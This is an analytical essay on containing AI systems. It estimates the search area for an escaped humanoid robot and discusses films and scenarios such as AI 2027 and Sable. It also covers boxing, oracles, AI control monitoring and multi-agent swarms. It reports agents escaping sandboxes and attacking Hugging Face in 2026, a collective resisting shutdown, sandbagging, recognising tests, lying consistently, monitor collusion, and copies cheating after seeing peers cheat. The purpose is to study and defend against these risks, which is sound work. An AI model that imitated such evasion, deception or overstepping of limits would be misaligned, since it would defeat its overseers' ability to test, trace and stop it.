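A humanoid robot that escaped from a laboratory, as the android escapes from its maker's house in the film *Ex Machina*, would need to recharge within hours. The current Atlas, which is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms, runs for four hours on a charge, or two with heavy lifting. In July 2026 the Chinese company UBTech said that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours*, 2026). That November it announced a humanoid with an eight-hour battery (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026).

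At a slow walking pace of one metre a second, the robot covers 3.6 kilometres an hour. If nobody knows which way it went, the area to search is a circle that grows with the square of the time:

| Time since it left | Greatest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3 km | 0.3 km² |
| 1 hour | 3.6 km | 41 km² |
| 4 hours (Atlas's battery) | 14.4 km | 650 km² |
| 8 hours (Walker S3's battery) | 28.8 km | 2,600 km² |

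Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, but only at a charging station. Elsewhere, it would need either a power supply and about an hour and a half to recharge, or somebody to fit a spare battery. A van travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would take the robot farther in half an hour than Walker S3 could walk on a full charge, so with a van the battery would hardly limit how far the robot could travel.

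An AI could control a robot over a radio link or from the robot's own computer, and each option has drawbacks. The G1 robot that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied has 8 gigabytes of memory in its main computer, enough for at most 16 billion weights at half a byte each, with no room for anything else. A model with a trillion weights would have to run in a data centre and steer the robot over a mobile network. The phone company could then see roughly where the robot was, and the model would lose control of the robot if the connection were cut. A small model on board could switch the radios off and keep the robot walking, but it would be less capable and could not get help from other instances.

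If the robot had a mobile connection and kept sending status reports like the G1's, its maker would receive one every five minutes, or every 300 metres. The reports the researchers captured did not include a position, but they would still show the remaining charge, and the network address might give a rough location.

Investigators would have to collect the other records from several owners. The times below are rough estimates for a cooperative city, counted from when somebody raises the alarm.

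| Record | Who holds it | What it adds | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door log, indoor cameras, Wi-Fi log | The laboratory | When the robot left, and by which door | Minutes |
| Calls from passers-by | The police | A sighting and a direction | Minutes, if anyone is about |
| Number-plate readers | The police and Flock's other customers | Vehicles that were near the door | Minutes for an officer with a login |
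| Status reports | The maker, perhaps abroad | Charge left, network address | Minutes to days |
| Mobile connection | The phone company | The nearest mast | Hours |
| Doorbells and shop cameras | Householders, shops, cloud companies | The route, street by street | Hours to days |

Patchy camera coverage may be enough. If the robot passes 20 cameras and investigators can quickly search only one in ten, the chance that at least one of the searchable cameras recorded it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. (This treats the cameras as independent, which they are not if the robot takes a route with no searchable cameras at all.)

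The police could combine most of these records within a day, but the laboratory could combine very few without police help. The biggest delay may come before anyone notices the robot is missing. A guard who responds to a door alarm within five minutes has only a few streets to search, but if staff don't find the empty stand until morning, the robot may already be hidden in a garage with a flat battery. As humanoids become more common, passers-by may also become less useful as witnesses. More than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's summary of figures from Counterpoint Research.

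A tracking tag sealed inside the robot's casing would solve much of the problem cheaply. Luggage trackers report their position through strangers' phones, so one could keep working after the robot's own radios stopped transmitting. The laboratory could then find the robot without looking at anyone's doorbell footage.

### Whether mass surveillance would make AI easier to contain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for very broad surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He argued that if some future technology let small groups destroy civilisation, societies might survive only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack in time. The argument could extend to AI, because a system that tried to gain power outside its data centre would need robots, chips, electricity or human helpers, and cameras could reveal all of these. The system would also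 find it hard to falsify records with many separate owners.

The main objection is that whoever controls the network gets the same view as the police. Most of the delays in the table above come from people asking permission, a step that an intruder with stolen logins would skip. The intruder could look up where a company's security staff live as easily as the police could look for a robot. If the cameras fed one central system, the intruder could also remove the robot from the search results.

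People using AI may be a greater danger here than an AI acting alone. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a large network of informers. Many of those people had to keep cooperating for the system to work. Software that scans video and picks out suspects needs far fewer people, so a small group could monitor its opponents without persuading thousands of others to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar point about soldiers and officials.

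Supporters of surveillance can reply that the cameras already exist, and that an intruder could use them whether or not they are used for containment. That is a good reason to let police search existing footage for a missing robot under a warrant, but a weak reason to build more cameras or connect them all, because each new connection adds to what an intruder could see.

The incidents of 2026 also weaken the case for mass surveillance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in data centres, so OpenAI could have seen what they were doing from its own logs, but street cameras would not have helped. Containment depends mostly on knowing what certain machines are doing, whereas mass surveillance mostly records people. A register of large robots, with sealed tags and a rule that they broadcast an identifier as drones do, would help find a missing machine while revealing much less about everybody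 else. It would work less well if the owner wanted to hide the robot and had the tools to open its casing.

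## The isolated machine in film and in practice

The agents that got past their limits in 2026 had no bodies and numbered in the hundreds or thousands. Films have taught people to expect dangerous AI to be something like a humanoid robot on the run, a single machine that escapes from a building. Films and written scenarios are still good test cases, because the writer has to decide how the machine is confined and how it escapes.

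### Three films

In *Ex Machina* (2014), the android Ava lives in a locked apartment in the remote house of her maker, Nathan. Nathan invites a programmer, Caleb, to spend a week judging whether Ava thinks. Ava can cause power cuts, which switch off the cameras and let the two talk unobserved. She wins Caleb's sympathy, and he secretly changes the security system so that the doors open in a power cut instead of locking. Once Ava is out, a second android, Kyoko, stabs Nathan in the back, and Ava kills him. She leaves Caleb locked in and departs in the helicopter that had come for him.

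Ava's isolation failed because of what was inside the house: the wiring, a guest, and another machine that Nathan did not consider a danger. Nathan expected Ava to manipulate Caleb, which was the real test, but he ran it with a usable exit and no other guard. Ava also knew a great deal about people before she met Caleb, because Nathan had trained her on his search engine's data and on recordings from the world's phones.

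*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) begins with the United States handing control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain. The seal that protects Colossus from attackers also prevents its operators from getting in to switch it off. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, and the Americans hope to learn what Guardian can do. The computers start with simple arithmetic and soon exchange messages that no human can interpret. When the governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other side, and the governments quickly restore the connection.

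Cutting the link between two machines is a safe remedy only if neither can punish the people who cut it. A company faces a milder form of this problem when it can no longer do its work with its agents switched off.

Nobody tries to confine the AI in *Her* (2013). Theodore falls in love with his operating system, Samantha, then learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. A current model could handle that many conversations on ten racks, at Epoch AI's figure of about 870 per rack. But Samantha is one character who remembers every conversation, whereas a current model would run 8,317 instances that had no information about one another. At the end of the film, all the operating systems leave together. A real model could fail all its users at once without its instances agreeing to, because they share the same weights.

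### Two scenarios with hundreds of thousands of copies

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Its staff start using "Agent-4" to mean all the copies together. *AI 2027* explains in a note that a single copy does not mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Testing one copy for resistance to shutdown would therefore find nothing wrong. Agent-4 also recognises OpenBrain's tests, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

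In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. The half a million instances can then communicate only in English on the company's chat system, where weaker models read everything. Researchers also take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them from one another and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies all settle on the same simple lie, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. Questions about details have no such obvious shared answer, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

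A rough calculation supports this part of the story. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two copies that were trying to match gave the same answer to a simple open question 72% of the time. If every follow-up question required an invented answer and the copies matched equally often on each, the probability that their stories still agreed after ten questions would be

0.72¹⁰ ≈ 4%.

A lie that stays close to the truth needs less invention, so a skilled liar would do better. Honest copies also make mistakes, so investigators would need to know how often honest copies contradict one another. Even so, isolating instances can help people investigate them as well as restrain them. It is harder to believe that Agent-4 would allow the lock at all, since it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and might have seen the plan.

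In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 never tries to leave its data centre. AI 2027 treats escape as possible but not the most likely path, because someone would eventually notice, while an AI that stays put keeps its access to chips and may be asked to design its successor. It also gives reasons why this could be wrong. The AI might find it hard to give a successor its own goals, companies racing each other might penalise a failed escape only mildly, and copies outside could act without human approval.

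In the other ending, the American and Chinese systems make a deal and create a joint successor, much as Colossus and Guardian merge in the film.

The second scenario comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that they present it as only one example of how a disaster might happen. Their AI, Sable, runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours and thinks mostly in long lists of numbers. The book compares it to "200,000 brains sharing memories" rather than to 200,000 people talking, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each chip produces 100 lists a second, for a total of more than a trillion. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

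80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* presents AI in Context's video version of the story. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies that reason in text, as current models do, because the makers wanted to show that a risky scenario does not require major breakthroughs. The change also makes containment easier. Separate copies have to write to one another, which gives people messages to intercept that they would not have with one mind spread over 200,000 chips. The agents in the July attack wrote to one another in readable English.

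Sable's maker, Galvanic, is fairly careful. It uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which are traps that tempt an AI to misbehave. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, says this was meant to keep readers from blaming Sable's success on careless owners. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book appeared, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. A test of what one system can do is therefore unreliable if the system has a reason to do badly. The story has no rival as capable as Sable, which the website defends partly on grounds of realism. A rival could expose Sable or, like Guardian, join it.

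### What a lone character makes easy to believe

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan could have ended the danger by disabling Ava's body, but to stop a model, people have to end every instance and guard the weights, because anyone who has the weights can start more. Caleb could spend a week with Ava and feel that he had met the whole of her, but a week with one instance would tell him much less about 1,000 instances that had read one another's messages. Ava also had few possible allies, while an agent in a badly isolated sandbox may find hundreds of others working on similar problems.

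Caleb's change of heart is the part of *Ex Machina* that best applies to real systems. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. He published conversations with it and found it a lawyer, and Google fired him. LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and nothing suggests it was trying to recruit anyone.

Isolation from the outside world reduces the number of people an AI can work on. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would help an AI against its owner's wishes. A machine with a single keeper then has a 0.1% chance of finding help, but one that talks to 8,317 people finds at least one helper with probability

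1 − 0.999^8317 ≈ 99.98%.

This overstates the advantage of a large audience, because most users of a chatbot have no way to release it, whereas Caleb could reprogram the locks. A company that boxes an AI should therefore worry more about what each person who talks to it can do alone than about how many people talk to it.

### What boxing removes and what it leaves

Researchers use "boxing" to mean cutting an AI off from the outside world except for a narrow link that people guard. In 2002, Yudkowsky used the AI-box experiment to test the human guards. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper wins by not letting the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI and won the first two games. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He kept the conversations secret.

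*AI 2027* describes it as amazing that any gatekeepers lose, since they need only keep refusing. It also mentions games between other players, with wins on both sides. Three wins for the AI player in five games are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the gatekeepers were volunteers in a game where letting the AI out harmed nobody. The experiment is good evidence that some confident people can be persuaded, but it doesn't show how many.

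Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a stricter arrangement in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an "oracle" AI that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. It can influence people through its answers, which are useful only if people act on them.

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two ways to reduce that influence. One is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers, which leaves it no room to argue. The other removes the reward for manipulation. Suppose people ask for next month's wheat price, and a random device hides the answer from everyone in 1% of cases. The oracle's reward is

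E × accuracy,

where E is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if people read it. An answer written to sway its readers gains nothing, because the oracle earns a reward only when it has no readers.

This scheme can fail when many copies of the AI are running. If the device hides one copy's answer but people read another copy's, the second answer could push the wheat price towards what the first copy probably predicted, and the first copy would collect the reward. The second copy would have a reason to do this only if it cared about the first one's reward, but the safest design would still hide all the copies' answers at the same time.

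Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes physical containment from limits on information. A computer's circuits can emit radio signals, so physical containment may require metal shielding as well as disconnection from the network. A 2002 experiment shows that unplanned links can also appear. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, used automated trial and error to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signal from nearby computers. Escape was not a goal of the process, and the researchers had no reason to look for a radio.

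Bostrom also describes tripwires, such as a fake internet socket that shuts the AI down if it tries to connect. The automatic shutdown matters because staff can look at an alarm and let the work continue, as OpenAI's staff did after the alarm of June 27.

Later researchers have tried to make a box's openings hard to misuse instead of closing them all. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 play an attacker that hid flaws in some of the programs it wrote. A weaker, trusted model picked out the most suspicious programs for a small number of human checks. The researchers also tried using another copy of GPT-4 as the monitor. Because the two copies might collude, they mixed in programs with flaws they had planted. A monitor that ignored those flaws would be caught. It could safely protect its copy only if it could tell the copy's flaws from the planted ones, so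 the method depends on making the two kinds look alike.

### The cost of isolation, and testing in 2026

People run AI systems for their output, so somebody has to check whatever leaves an isolated machine. An instance that produces 10 tokens a second writes about 6 million a week. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours gets through about 800,000 tokens, so one instance would need seven or eight full-time readers. Nobody could read everything that 100,000 instances write, so companies would have to leave most of the checking to other models or run far fewer instances.

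Safer designs can also slow a company down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model that has to reason in readable English. The new model speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival starts to catch up. These figures are invented, but a company that expects a rival to skip this kind of precaution has a reason to skip it too.

Isolation also makes a test less realistic. An agent with no internet connection, no colleagues and a short task can tell that its situation is unusual, and some models behave better when they think somebody is watching. But a realistic test needs software packages, websites and long tasks, each of which may give the agent a way out. One shared package service was enough to break the isolation in OpenAI's July test. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that such escapes may be "the new normal", because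 more capable agents are more likely to create their own ways of communicating.

Recorded copies of websites, or a simulated internet, can give agents a realistic environment to explore without letting them affect anyone. This works well for looking up facts but less well for tasks such as negotiating with other companies' agents, because the designers must guess how those agents would respond.

### Four arrangements compared

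The table compares the lone android with three other arrangements that an operator might have to control. The second row covers instances that cannot reach one another but may still have access to the outside world.

| Arrangement | What people must stop | Channels that remain | How to trace it | What a test of one agent tells about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, cut off from the outside world | One process, and any machine it controls | Keepers, visitors, power and hardware | Logs and cameras at one site | There are no others, but the agent may behave differently once outside |
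| Many instances of one model, cut off from each other | Every instance, usually through one provider | None by design, but perhaps an overlooked shared service | One transcript per instance, in the provider's logs | A great deal, if prompts and tasks are similar |
| Networked copies of one model | Every instance, and the messages and files they leave | Shared files, message boards and public websites | Provider's logs matched with websites' records | Their starting tendencies, but not how they act after reading one another's messages |
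| Networked agents of different models | Instances at several providers, and any on private machines | Public websites and agreed protocols such as A2A | Each provider sees only its own agents | Little about agents with other weights |

A large group of AI instances is easiest to test and stop when the instances are cut off from one another. Their weakness is that they share the same errors, but an operator who finds a mistake in one has probably found one that they all make.

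A group of different models shares fewer errors than a group of copies, but it is harder to shut down if its members run at different companies. For shutdown, the number of companies matters more than the number of models. The July attack involved two models, but OpenAI ran both, so one company could have stopped all the agents. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, explores the harder case in which rival companies' models compete. Like the original scenario, it is a detailed story rather than evidence of what such models would do.

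### Whether tests of single agents miss what groups do

In *Her* and *AI 2027*, a group makes the important decisions. In 2026, several writers made the same point about real agents. Giansiracusa (2026) argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. In *AI swarms could fake public consensus* (City St George's), Andrea Baronchelli, who studies conventions among agents, calls for rules that go beyond the safety of single models.

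Bariach and Law (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on, and by the afternoon only those ten have a catch. Fewer boats may turn back next time. Law and reputation limit this kind of pressure among people, but AI agents have few such institutions.

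Bariach and Law call a group of agents an "unruly swarm" if aligning each member, or making it behave as people want, does not make the group's behaviour predictable. Their reasons are that well-behaved agents do not necessarily form a well-behaved group, and that any real environment will also contain agents that behave badly. They still regard training safe agents as essential.

The boats can be turned into a simple model. Suppose the bold agents earn more and operators respond by running more of them, so that the ratio of bold to cautious agents grows by 10% each round. Starting from 10 bold and 90 cautious, the two kinds are equal after n rounds, where

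(10/90) × 1.1ⁿ = 1.

This gives n of about 23, so a modest advantage can undo good training fairly quickly if nobody penalises the bold agents. The pressure acts on operators' choices, so it applies most clearly to agents from competing companies. Copies of one model start out alike, but they can come to differ through what they read, as DeepMind's mathematics agents did when some saw others cheat and did the same.

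Faults in individual agents made the July attack possible, but the group supplied the information and pressure that turned those faults into a break-in. Many of the agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions, and if all of them had refused, the group could not have attacked anybody. One could therefore argue that the attack was a failure of individual agents, which better training would have prevented, and that explaining it does not require a theory of swarms. The transcripts partly support this view, but they also show agents that hesitated and then went ahead because their peers had.

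*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), which *Noema* published in October, challenges the usual account in a different way. Its title rejects the word "rogue", but the essay accepts that the systems pose risks. The newsletter baronca, in *AI: the swarm is here*, likewise calls the July incident coordination, not "an awakening". The agents had a goal, useful skills, weak points to exploit and a place to leave information, so they needed neither a shared consciousness nor a commander who knew the whole plan. This description is more useful to a tester than talk of a hive mind, because a tester can change each condition and see what happens.

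Others think something closer to a group identity was involved. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that such agents may form tribes rather than swarms. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* builds on research in which models changed what they identified with, such as their weights or the current conversation, after talking to someone who held a particular theory of model identity. It proposes that the July message board may have spread a swarm identity in the same way. If so, an agent could pass every test before it joined a group and change afterwards. The idea is untested for that incident, and in the quiz game, telling Gemma's copies that they shared weights made little difference in groups of 16 or more.

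Single-agent tests have a problem of scale even if agents never influence one another. When a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%.

At that rate, 100,000 instances each doing one similar task would produce about 300 failures. A company that tests one instance at a time can reduce this uncertainty by running more tests, but more single-instance tests will not show what changes when agents interact.

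Contact with other agents can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, as it did when Gemma's copies read a page full of other copies' notes in the quiz game. But the researchers found the cause by showing such a page to pairs of copies, so a tester can learn much about a group from one or two agents if those agents see what they would see in the group. Tan and colleagues also predicted the behaviour of small swarms from pairs, and Flint and colleagues simulated populations from single agents' responses. These results count against the strongest reading of Bariach and Law's claim, which is that group behaviour cannot be predicted from individuals at all. But neither method was tried on agents that worked for days and invented new plans, and the predictions from pairs failed for larger swarms.

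The most clearly collective failures so far have been fairly mild, such as groups that failed to pool their facts and agents that flooded a queue with requests. In the worst incidents, individual agents were already willing to break rules. Testing single agents on impossible tasks, with long time limits and something to gain by cheating, would probably reveal that willingness, though it could not show how far a group would take it.

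Some researchers expect groups of agents to make AI safer. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues argue that developers should combine agents in ways people can understand, while limiting each agent's abilities and resources. A test of one agent is then informative, because its limits hold whatever the others tell it. For example, an agent that cannot reach a website cannot join an attack on it. But the limits must also hold when agents cooperate, since one agent may give another a login or tool that the second was not supposed to have.

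Testing a group is also more dangerous than testing one agent. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents working independently will find one, and if they share a message board, that agent can tell the others. A company testing how 1,000 agents behave together therefore needs a stronger sandbox than it would for one agent, and staff who will stop the test when an alarm sounds.
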